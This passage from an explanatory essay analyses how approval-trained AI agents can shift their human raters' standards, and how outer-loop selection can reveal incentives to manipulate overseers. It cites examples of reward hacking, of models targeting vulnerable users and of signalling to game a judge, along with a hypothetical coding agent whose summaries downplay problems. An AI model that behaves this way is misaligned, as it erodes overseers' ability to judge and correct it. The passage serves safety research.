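Here $r(x,y\mid\theta)$ is how highly a rater in state $\theta$ values response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ converts the difference between two values into the probability that she prefers $y$ to $y'$. If states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as noise, and averaging reduces it. If they shift in one direction for a long time, the average shifts too. When 100 raters all score 0.05 too high, their average is 0.05 too high, as it would be with 10,000 such raters. Correlation between raters also makes averaging less effective. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, 100 raters reduce noise only about as much as nine independent ones.

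The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test, mainly about distressing working conditions, and does not show that any real dataset is affected by it. For drift, the agent is a more likely common cause, since raters who all judge the same agent get used to the same habits. Averaging ratings therefore works well when raters' states vary independently, but poorly when the raters have all seen similar work. A rater's state matters little when the question has a checkable answer, such as whether a test runs.

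### The rater's state responds to past outputs

Standards also change for reasons unrelated to an agent. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports growing prediction errors in models fitted to answers that participants had already given, so the models cannot have caused the change. If all of a rater's change is like this, the agent follows the rater's standards without influencing them, and there is no feedback loop. This would be the case at a company where raters who work with a reference agent change just as much as those who work with the agent in training.

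It is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the controlled experiments the mix of items did change people's judgements. A rater's standards may move towards what she sees, as when long comments come to look normal, or away from it, as when flaws become rare and she starts to call more steps flawed. Either change is enough for the argument, provided that it outlasts the session.

An agent whose outputs barely change during training also gives its rater little to adapt to. In *Pref-GUIDE*, people's inconsistent scoring of similar behaviour was less obvious in Bowling, a short game in which the screen changes little, than in two longer games that required exploration.

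### Training follows present approval

Training may follow a rater's present approval only loosely. A company might pool six months of scores, so that the policy follows a mixture of old and new standards. RLHF also commonly penalizes the policy for moving far from the model that existed before this stage of training, even if the raters come to like something else. And if the scores come from a frozen approval model, the policy does not follow the raters' later standards at all.

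The premise is most accurate when the agent gets fresh scores quickly and any such penalty is weak. Between these extremes, looser training might stop the drift or only slow it, and a small model helps determine which.

### A worked illustration

The model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and not fitted to data. Let the rater's standard $s$ be the number of comment lines, per hundred lines of code, at which she starts to approve. She most approves of slightly more than that, namely $s+d$. After each output $x$, her standard moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards what she has just seen:

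$$s_{t+1}=s_t+a(x_t-s_t)$$

A myopic learner that has worked out her present taste always produces $x_t=s_t+d$. Putting this into the equation gives

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+ad$$

With $a=0.05$ and $d=0.2$, the standard rises by 0.01 lines per step, or 5 lines after 500 steps. If the rater's threshold for approval began at 10 comment lines per hundred, it is now 15.

Every output is exactly what the rater most approves of at that moment, so step 500 gets the same top score as step 1, and a chart of approval during training would be flat. To see the change, someone would have to judge the latest output by the standard the rater held at the start. By that standard, it has 5 too many comment lines per hundred.

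The agent also wouldn't gain by setting the rater's standard directly, because it can earn the top score at every value of $s$. A learner that added up all later scores would make the same choices as the myopic one. There is still an incentive for influence in the broader sense used by Carroll and colleagues, because every policy that earns the highest score also changes the rater.

### What stops the drift

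If $d=0$, the rater most approves of what she is used to. The best output then equals her standard, so seeing it doesn't change her standard. Real outputs would vary, so suppose they scatter at random around her standard, typically differing from it by 0.2 lines. After 500 steps, her standard will have moved by about 0.2 lines in either direction. In the basic case, the outputs were just as far from her standard but always on the same side of it, and her standard shifted by 5 lines.

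The drift also stops if something pulls the rater back. For example, she might reread the original guidelines every morning. With a pull of strength $b$ towards the starting standard $s_0$, the equation becomes

$$s_{t+1}=s_t+ad-b(s_t-s_0)$$

The pull grows with the distance from $s_0$ and balances the push at a shift of $ad/b$. With $b=0.02$, the shift is $0.01/0.02=0.5$ lines, and her standard gets halfway there in about 34 steps. If the pull were a tenth as strong, her standard would move 5 lines before it stopped.

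Slower training slows the drift but does not stop it. If the policy closes 5 per cent of the gap to the most approved output at each step, the standard rises about half as fast. A penalty for leaving the starting policy does limit the drift. Suppose the learner minimizes the squared distance from the most approved output plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the starting standard, where the policy also began. The shift then levels off at $d/\lambda$, which is 2 lines for $\lambda=0.1$. By then the agent writes fewer comments than the rater would like, so the penalty reduces approval somewhat.

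| Case | Shift in the standard after 500 steps |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 lines up |
| She most approves of what she is used to ($d=0$) | None |
| Outputs scatter at random around her standard | About 0.2 lines, up or down |
| She moves away from what she sees ($a=-0.05$) | 5 lines down |
| The policy closes 5 per cent of the gap per step | About 2.5 lines up |
| Penalty of strength 0.1 for leaving the starting policy | About 1.8 lines up, levelling off at 2 |
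| Pull of strength 0.02 towards the starting standard | 0.5 lines up |

The model's assumption that $d$ is constant is doubtful once standards have drifted far. A rater who likes slightly more commentary than usual at 10 lines per hundred may find at 40 that she can no longer see the code. Her $d$ would then shrink to zero or turn negative, and the drift would end. This safeguard works best when a single output is enough to show that the drift has gone too far. Tests may gradually become less thorough without any one of them looking plainly wrong.

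### Conditions for an equilibrium

Researchers have studied similar loops under the name performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it is supposed to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation system whose recommended route becomes congested because drivers follow it. The simplest remedy is to retrain on the newest data, but the retrained model changes the data again.

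Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extend this account to settings where the next data depend on the present data as well as on the model in use. For instance, a loan applicant's finances next year depend on both the bank's rule and her finances now. A rater's next judgement similarly depends on the agent's outputs and the standard she already has.

Brown and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles at an equilibrium if

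$$\varepsilon\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right)<1$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the next data change when the present data or the model changes by one unit. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ describe the loss, the measure of error that retraining minimizes. Their ratio $\beta/\gamma$ limits how far retraining moves the model when the data move by one unit. Without memory, the weaker condition $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$ is enough. Memory adds the extra $\varepsilon$ because old data carry over into new data.

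They show with a small example that the stricter condition is needed. The data are a single number $m$, and retraining sets the model $x$ equal to the latest value of $m$. The data then respond:

$$m_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon m_t+\varepsilon x_{t+1},\qquad x_{t+1}=m_t$$

Together these give $m_{t+1}=1+2\varepsilon m_t$. Starting from 1 with $\varepsilon=0.4$, the values 1, 1.8, 2.44, … approach 5. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the values 1, 2.2, 3.64, … grow without limit. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, $m$ rises by exactly 1 every round, which is the rater's drift with $a=0.5$ and $d=2$ if $m$ is the output she most approves of. Her basic case is therefore on the boundary between settling and growing without limit, and even a weak pull back to the starting standard makes it settle.

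The theorem only partly covers slow-moving standards. Because $\beta$ is never smaller than $\gamma$, the condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be below one half, so more than half of any old difference must disappear in each round. A rater who keeps 93 per cent of her old standard after each output, as in the version with the pull, does not meet the condition. Her standard still settles, which is consistent with the theorem because the condition is sufficient for settling but not necessary. If the agent were updated only after every ten outputs, the same rater would meet the condition, since she would forget more than half of her old standard in each round.

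Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to check in practice whether people respond according to a fixed rule, let alone how sensitive the response is. They therefore present their guarantees as conditional, saying that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

At Brown and colleagues' equilibrium, the model is the best one for the present data, and the data no longer change while that model is in use. For the rater, this means the agent produces what she most approves of, and seeing it no longer shifts her standard. The equilibrium does not guarantee that her standard is good or close to where it began. With the weaker pull, she settles 5 lines from her starting point, the same distance she covers in 500 steps with no pull.

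Under the theorem, the equilibrium is also unique, so a strict rater and a lenient one who respond to outputs by the same rule will end with the same standard, whichever of them was right to begin with. A rater's starting standard affects the final one only if it is part of the rule, as it is when the rater keeps returning to her original guidelines.

A second theorem limits how far the equilibrium can be from the optimal model, which Brown and colleagues define as the model with the lowest long-run loss on the data it brings about. For the rater, that loss measures how far the agent's outputs are from what she approves of after adapting to them. In the version with the pull, the optimal fixed output is 0.7 lines above her starting standard. The agent produces exactly this output once her standard has settled at 0.5, so the optimum by this measure includes all of the drift.

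Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, which reacted to a bank's lending rule with different delays. Unless the reactions were very strong, the rule became highly accurate long before it stopped changing. High accuracy was therefore weak evidence that the rule had settled, and a steady approval rate is similarly weak evidence that a rater's standard has.

Two papers from 2026 loosen the assumptions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) mixes data that respond to the model with data that change for outside reasons. Retraining can tolerate a stronger response to the model when the outside share is larger, and twice as strong a response if at least half of the data always come from outside. A fixed outside share thus works rather like the pull on the rater. But when the outside part changes, for example because a company rewrites its guidelines every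 quarter, the equilibrium moves and retraining has to keep up with it.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, go further and assume nothing about how the data depend on past models. Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. Many common methods, including some forms of gradient descent, have this property. Farina and Perdomo prove that any deterministic algorithm of this kind produces what they call a performatively stable sequence of models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$:

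$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(L_t(\theta_t)-L_t(\theta')\big)\le\delta_T\quad\text{for every fixed model }\theta'$$

Here $L_t(\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model $\theta$ on the data from round $t$, which may depend on every model used so far. The margin $\delta_T$ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds $T$ grows. In words, no fixed model would have done better on the data that actually appeared.

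Farina and Perdomo conclude that common training methods prevent runaway feedback loops, meaning that the learner has no reason to switch to some other fixed model. The people who supply the data can still keep changing. In the basic comment example, the agent matches the rater's taste exactly at every step, while the best fixed output would miss it by 1.25 lines on average over the 500 steps. The sequence therefore counts as performatively stable even though the rater's standard never stops rising. The comparison takes her 500 states as given, so it leaves out what she would have approved of if she had seen different outputs.

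Farina and Perdomo point out that a stable model may not be a good one. They cite earlier examples in which a stable model has the highest possible loss once its effect on the data is included, and they leave open when stable models are also optimal.

### Three effects of a longer horizon

A longer horizon would make no difference in the comment example, because the top score is the same at every standard, but it can matter a great deal in other cases. Carroll and colleagues distinguish three effects, two of which favour short horizons.

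If manipulating someone takes twenty coordinated steps, a learner that optimizes over fewer than twenty cannot discover the plan in training. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that needs no plan. In the comment example, a one-step learner shifts the rater by 5 lines over 500 steps.

A short horizon also makes some influence less worthwhile, because influence often lowers scores before it raises them, as it does when the agent converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a person with two possible states and a permanent change from one to the other. If the average score per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, a learner that maximizes the sum of the person's scores will cause the change once its horizon is long enough.

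The remaining effect favours long horizons, because a short one can leave out the later harm of influence. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a recommender system that can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a higher score at first, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, and later scores fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives clickbait 10 and news 8, while a disillusioned one gives clickbait 3 and news 1. A learner with a horizon of one step always chooses clickbait, because it scores higher with either user. Over ten steps its total score is $10+9\times3=37$, while showing only news would have scored 80. A learner with a longer horizon would take the later drop into account and avoid clickbait. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

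A coding agent could do similar harm. Suppose it adds a confident summary to every step, and the rater scores these steps higher because they are easier to follow. Over several weeks, she discovers that the summaries downplay problems. She stops believing them, has to check everything herself, and becomes reluctant to approve even good steps. A learner that counted her later scores could attribute their drop to the early summaries, but a myopic learner gives those summaries full credit for the scores they earned at the time.

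In principle, the rater could provide the missing foresight through non-myopic approval, by marking a summary down because she expects such summaries to reduce her trust. But her task is to judge how much a step will help the program. To include the effect on herself, she would have to predict how she would react to hundreds of similar steps.

Lengthening the horizon brings back the planned influence that myopic optimization was meant to prevent. It may also fail to account for the rater's loss of trust, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards only within an episode, and a loss of trust over several weeks spans many episodes. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the learner counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps ahead. Such a learner would account for the damage to the rater's trust only if it appeared within those steps. Carroll and colleagues conclude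 that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

### Indifference to the rater

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences may also have no incentive to preserve them, so it may still change them incidentally. Under myopic optimization, if two steps earn the same score now, training does not favour the one that leaves the rater's standard unchanged. In the paper's simulated news service, showing an article always raises a user's interest in its topic, so interests shift even when the learner has found no way to exploit the change.

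An agent with no incentive to influence something is safe only if its side effects on that thing are unlikely to be bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), a paper on removing incentives to control sensitive parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, states this assumption openly. It is plausible when side effects are small and random, because they mostly cancel. Approval training makes them less random, since it selects the outputs that a rater likes, and these may all differ from her standard in the same direction. In the comment example, the shift is 0.2 lines when the differences are random and 5 lines when they share a direction.

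Giving the agent a reason to keep the rater as she is would cause other problems. Krueger and colleagues usually prefer that the agent be indifferent, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. If a coding agent were rewarded for holding its rater's standard constant, it would gain by hiding a failure that would teach her to distrust an unsafe software library. Carroll and colleagues examine a stricter rule, which allows only policies that leave a person's natural course of change unaltered. In most of their examples, the only optimal policy under this rule is to do nothing.

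## When a short-sighted learner exploits the change after all

In the comment example, the agent shifted its rater's standard without gaining anything. But if some part of the training process keeps the changes that raise later scores and discards the rest, the company can end up with an agent that makes its raters easier to please, even though nobody rewarded any single action for its later effects.

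Strong feedback alone does not show that a short-sighted learner has exploited the change. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of watching and each predicted minute adds 0.8. If the platform keeps retraining for accuracy, its prediction rises from 2 minutes to 3.6, then 4.88, and levels off at 10, where it is correct. People then watch for five times as long as quality alone would account for, even though training rewarded only accuracy. If the platform instead compared several models and kept whichever led to the most viewing, it would be selecting for inflated predictions.

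### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues use four terms for this difference. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

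A coding agent has an incentive to make its rater lenient whenever leniency would raise the agent's total score. One-step training normally hides this incentive. Krueger and colleagues compare this with supervised learning, where a model would score better by fitting the test data. Researchers hide that incentive, but don't remove it, by keeping the test data away from the model. A change in procedure can reveal a hidden incentive even if the reward stays the same. Theorem 3.1 does not cover such changes, because it concerns only the objective as written.

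It is hard to tell from behaviour whether an incentive is hidden. A learner that is too small, too briefly trained or unlucky may fail to pursue an incentive that has been revealed to it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any revealed incentive.

### A game against one's own last move

One of the tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous action. It chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing what it did before, and receives these rewards:

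| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round than cooperating, whatever the agent did last round. But cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1, so an agent that always defects earns −1/2 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. A truly myopic learner should defect every time, which is the behaviour the researchers want. Cooperation would mean that the learner is giving up immediate reward to get more later.

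A coding agent could similarly give up some approval now for a more lenient rater later by pointing out a trivial flaw in its own work. The rater might mark that step down by half a point, but then trust the agent more, check the next step less closely and score it one point higher than she otherwise would.

The game also shows how a short-sighted learner and a process that compares long-run results can favour different policies. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) takes the distinction between stable and optimal models from performative prediction and applies it to reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score outputs. In the game, constant defection corresponds to a stable model, because an agent that has just defected does best by defecting again. Constant cooperation is not stable, but it earns more in the long run.

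In a second test of the idea, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best guess for each is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. That guess adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes the other number's entire variance from the error later.

### What the learners did

Plain one-step learners passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This copying forms an outer loop around each learner's ordinary training. In the game, each learner still gave no weight to the future and the reward table was unchanged, but large populations often learned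 to cooperate.

The failures depended on large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying. A larger population is more likely to contain a few agents that happen to cooperate a lot, and frequent copying gives their behaviour more chances to spread.

One simple learner, which used Q-learning, failed without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. This version gave no weight to the future, so its estimate for each action was the average reward that action had earned so far. It still cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. Ten of the full set of 30 runs failed this way, and the behaviour persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

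But Q-learning failed only when the researchers specially chose its starting conditions. They gave the agent one artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and set up the first round as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a one-step learner can fail on its own, but not that this is common.

### Selection over a longer period

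Krueger and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. One is that the outer loop compares learners over a longer period than any of them optimizes. Suppose the outer loop copies learners every ten rounds, based only on their reward in the tenth. A habitual cooperator earns 0 in that round because it also cooperated in the ninth, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. The outer loop therefore copies the cooperator, although one-step training would push the cooperator towards defection.

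To isolate this mechanism, the researchers replaced the copying with an outer learner that maximized the total reward over the last few rounds. Cooperation appeared only when that total covered more than one round.

### A policy and the state it has already produced

Population-based training also failed when copying took place after every round, and a longer period cannot explain that failure. The other proposed mechanism is that an agent's current policy correlates with the state that policy has already produced. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to collect the benefits of earlier cooperation.

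Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop replaces another agent with a copy of it. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, because it is playing against its own earlier defection, while the new copy earns 1/2. The outer loop then replaces the original with a copy of the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. If we continue the arithmetic, both defectors now earn −1/2 while the other three agents earn 0, so the outer loop starts to replace defectors with cooperators. By the sixth round all five cooperate again.

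The same correlation can mislead a learner that averages its past rewards. Let $p$ be the share of rounds in which the previous action was the same as the present one, and suppose this share is equal for both actions. The average rewards are then

$$Q(\text{defect})=-\tfrac12p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12-p,\qquad Q(\text{cooperate})=-(1-p)=p-1$$

If the previous action is equally likely to be either one, $p$ is 0.5 and defecting looks better, because it averages 0 while cooperating averages −0.5. If $p$ is 0.9, cooperating looks better, because it averages −0.1 while defecting averages −0.4. The two averages are equal at $p=0.75$. Defecting still earns 1/2 more than cooperating in every round, but the averages combine the value of an action with the value of the situation in which the agent usually takes it.

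A log of approval scores could mislead a company in the same way. Suppose steps in which the agent reports a trivial flaw average 0.8, and other steps average 0.7. Versions of the agent that often report flaws may have worked mainly with raters who had come to trust them. Any given rater might score the same step lower with the report than without it, but a learner that used only the averages would still reinforce reporting trivial flaws.

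### News readers who become easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues also looked for the effect in their simulated news service, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click and chooses one to display at the top. Displaying an article raises interest in its topic. It also makes that type of user more likely to return, by an amount that depends on how much they already like the article. The service can therefore become more accurate by predicting its users better, changing their interests, or ending up with users who are easier to predict.

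The researchers compared 20 ordinary learners with 20 under population-based training, which copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Copying raised accuracy faster. It also sped up changes in the mix of users and made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

Only learners with an accuracy above 60 per cent showed the extra change. Below that level, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only relatively strong learners can pick up the revealed incentive. If this carries over to approval training, a test on a weak agent could be falsely reassuring, because a stronger agent trained the same way might exploit its raters.

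The simulation is very crude, and the researchers built the changes in users into it, so it tests only whether an outer loop makes those changes larger or faster. The results also held only when the user types started out in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. A rating team may not meet either condition.

### Outer loops in a laboratory

Developers already retrain reward models periodically, fitting them to new preference data on the current policy's outputs (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*). This is an outer loop, but it updates the judge and does not choose between agents.

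A company might also choose between checkpoints (saved versions of a model), training settings or release candidates on the basis of later human ratings. That this could reveal an incentive to change raters is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' experiments, not a documented finding about any laboratory. For example, suppose two versions of the coding agent each work with their own team of raters for four weeks, and the average scores are as follows:

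| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Version B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Neither version changes during these weeks. Version B's scores rise because its clear, confident summaries lead its team to check less. If the company releases whichever version scores better in week 4, it picks B, although raters who had seen neither version would prefer A. Repeating this choice over many generations would favour agents that make their raters lenient, even if every update within each generation was myopic.

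The inference depends on who supplies the later ratings. If one group of new raters compares all the candidates, a candidate gains nothing from having made its earlier raters more lenient. The danger arises when each candidate is scored by people it has already influenced.

What the company carries forward, and how often, also matters. Population-based training copies the learners' weights, so it can preserve a policy that has changed its environment. An outer loop that chooses only a learning rate has less control. A company that compares four checkpoints twice a year applies much weaker selection than an experiment with hundreds of agents and frequent copying. But a few choices could be enough if the candidates differ greatly in how they affect raters.

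An outer loop could also favour agents that change who does the rating. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models a system whose users decide whether to stay, so that groups who get accurate predictions grow and other groups shrink. Similarly, if the strictest raters move to another project because version B's long summaries annoy them, B's average score will rise even though no individual's standard has changed.

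### A case where foresight corrects errors

Retraining the judge can make myopia itself harmful. Gauthier and colleagues analyse a policy whose outputs supply the data for the next reward model. A policy that took this into account would maximize an effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\langle\bar g,\mathcal I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the current reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The vector $\mathcal I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would change if retraining gave that response more weight, and $\bar g$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average reward. The added term, which standard methods leave out, is therefore positive for responses that would make the next reward model give the policy a higher average reward.

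In their simplest setting, retraining pulls the reward model's score $r$ towards a fixed true value $U(x,y)$. The added term equals $-k(r-U)$, where $k$ is positive if raising the score of this output also tends to raise the scores of the policy's other outputs. Suppose $k=0.5$ and an output scores 0.9 but is worth only 0.5. Its effective reward is $0.9-0.5\times0.4=0.7$, because retraining on it would reduce the overestimate. A myopic policy ignores this correction and keeps exploiting the error. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call alignment collapse, where retraining on the exploitative outputs reinforces the errors. Restoring the missing term prevented the collapse in small simulations and in a test with the language model Llama-3.2-1B.

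Gauthier and colleagues' remedy relies on the true value staying fixed. If the new preference data come from raters whose standards have changed, retraining moves the reward model towards those standards. A policy with complete foresight would then also gain from outputs that make the raters more generous. The term the remedy adds covers the reward model's parameters, not the people who supply the data, so it does not reward such influence. Extending the foresight to the raters would restore the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

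### Ngo's case against myopic training

In his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo questioned whether myopic training prevents manipulation at all. Farquhar and colleagues cite the essay as a challenge to their approach. Ngo first argues that myopic training makes supervision harder, because a supervisor who must judge an action before its consequences appear has to predict them, while in ordinary reinforcement learning she only has to recognise a good outcome.

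He also argues that myopic training and ordinary training can encourage the same behaviour. Any fixed approval function $M$ has an equivalent reward for an agent that looks ahead:

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount. Suppose the rater would give a step an approval of 8 and the best step after it an approval of 5. With no discounting, the equivalent reward for the first step is $8 - 5 = 3$. An agent that adds up rewards gets 3 now and can expect 5 from then on, for a total of 8, so it ranks actions the same way a myopic agent would.

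Ngo points out that this equivalence fails if the agent can influence the training process. It therefore does not apply when what a rater reads changes her standards, because the agent's actions then change $M$.

Ngo makes a separate argument about manipulation, using the example of an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a sequence of paragraphs that make up a good book but also contain propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest in enough detail to encounter the propaganda, which persuades her a little. She then scores the first paragraph slightly higher, so training reinforces the plan to manipulate her. Ngo argues that if she can't predict in that much detail, she also can't train the agent for tasks in which such details matter. For instance, the supervisor of an agent that builds rockets must foresee which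 nuts and bolts it will need months later.

The argument is most convincing for a very capable supervisor who can simulate the agent's future work, and less so for a human who rates coding steps. She may approve a helper function because such functions usually prove useful, without imagining the next forty steps, let alone being persuaded by them. Ngo considers whether a supervisor's predictions could be good enough to judge useful plans but too imprecise to reproduce manipulation. He thinks this is unlikely because engineering generally depends on exact details more than persuasion does.

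### Shah's defence and Hubinger's reply

Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the MONA paper, agreed with Ngo that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks myopically. He still defended such training because he thought a small error in a reward for outcomes could make a catastrophic strategy score highly, while a small error in approval was unlikely to do so. He gave the example of an agent in a boat-racing game that went in circles because this earned it reward. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling.

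Ngo replied that a person handing out rewards could have stopped the circling too. He added that a supervisor who wants a highly competent agent must in practice judge actions by their expected consequences, and would therefore approve of gaining power whenever it helps. Much of their disagreement was over this point, since Shah expected that overseers could often judge in other ways, especially if they were more capable than the agent. Slow drift weakens Shah's argument somewhat, because it can turn a small error into a large one without any single bad judgement. But it does not refute it, since a rater whose standard for tests has slipped may still reject an obviously dangerous step.

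Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replied that Ngo's manipulation argument does not apply to imitation training. In imitation training, the overseer produces her own answer, perhaps with help from copies of the model, and the agent gets rewarded for matching it. She never estimates the consequences of the agent's action, so the agent cannot get more reward by making its plan look promising. Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception, but doubted that imitation would keep up with other methods.

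The overseer can still change when the agent learns by imitation. A programmer who reads the agent's code every day may start writing like it, which would make her demonstrations easier to match. Hubinger warned that a model trying to minimize its error over many episodes would give simpler answers to make its later work easier. That incentive is present under imitation too, and the training procedure has to keep it hidden from the model.

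### Approval before or after the rest of the run

Shah and Ngo also disagreed about what counts as myopic. Shah first suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole run and its outcome, then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo objected that this would again allow manipulation over several steps. If a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final state is excellent, she will score all of them higher. She then passes credit back to the earlier actions herself, so it makes little difference that the learning algorithm does not. Shah agreed that if the concern is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the supervisor should not wait that many actions before judging. Ngo later revised his essay to call the delayed version "semi-myopia", which makes supervision easier but also more open to manipulation.

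If the coding rater scores step 3 before step 4 exists, nothing in steps 4 to 20 can affect that score. If she waits until the end, a reassuring summary at step 20 can raise it, and training will reinforce whatever step 3 did to prepare for the summary. Training still uses only each action's own score, but that score now depends on later steps. She can learn from yesterday's outcomes before scoring today's steps without causing this problem, as long as she doesn't go back and change yesterday's scores.

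Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer forms the approval | What the agent can gain from |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | Steps that would help her do so |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose use she can foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor expects to pay off |
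| Finishes the task herself in a simulator or in reality | Also nudging her into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality and scores the outcome | The same hacks as in ordinary training |

The loan experiment shows what can go wrong when approval depends on the outcome. In one version, a frozen model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent could not coordinate with its later self, because the frozen model took the next step. The agent still learned to signal nationality through tone, as the ordinary agent had, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on nationality. Myopic optimization did not prevent this two-step hack, because the score for the first step already included the result of the second.

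### Tests on language models

The loan experiment comes closest to testing the timing question on a language model, but its overseer did not change. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether an outer loop can reveal a one-step language model's incentive to change its overseer. The judge did change in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment with Llama, but it was a retrained reward model, not a person.

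In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A model might similarly learn to exploit a rater whenever she is careless, but the finding does not show that selection would favour models that make raters careless.

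Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, returned to the grid world with the blocked camera and replaced the exact approval with learned approval models. None of the resulting agents showed the strong reward hacking seen under ordinary training, but the best did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under exact approval. Heath trained them for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and attributes the weak performance to too little optimization. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the agents did not pursue the incentive to hack, but they were too weak to show whether it was hidden.

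Some studies measure short-sightedness in language models by asking them questions. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave models choices between 1,000 dollars now and other amounts up to five years later. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) uses questions that offer a smaller immediate reward or a larger delayed one. The answers show a model's stated preferences about rewards in a scenario, but not which behaviours its training would reinforce. A model that always chose the immediate money could still be produced by a selection process that favours lenient raters.

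A direct test would give each of several copies of a one-step agent its own raters for a few weeks, keep the copies with the best later scores, and repeat. A parallel experiment would select copies the same way, but using scores from raters who had never seen any of them. If only the agents selected on their own raters' scores became better at loosening standards, the outer loop of repeated selection would have revealed the incentive to loosen them.

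## Telling unwanted drift from learning

Suppose that in March the coding rater traces a crash to a step she approved in February. The step caught every error and continued without reporting any, and she hadn't known to treat that as a bug. From then on she marks such steps down. Her standard has drifted, and if a reference agent would not have taught her the same lesson, the agent she was rating has influenced her. But nobody at the company would want her February standard back. Over the same months she has also come to accept thin tests, and the company would want to undo that change.

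### Whose standard should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system whose user can change. The objectives differ mainly in which version of the user scores each step. This choice matters a lot in the example of Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories after one exposure to them. In the table, he starts as a non-believer and the system has at least three steps.

| Whose standard scores each step | What the best policy does |
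|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step, added up over all steps | Converts him |
| Bob as he is at that step, one step at a time | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
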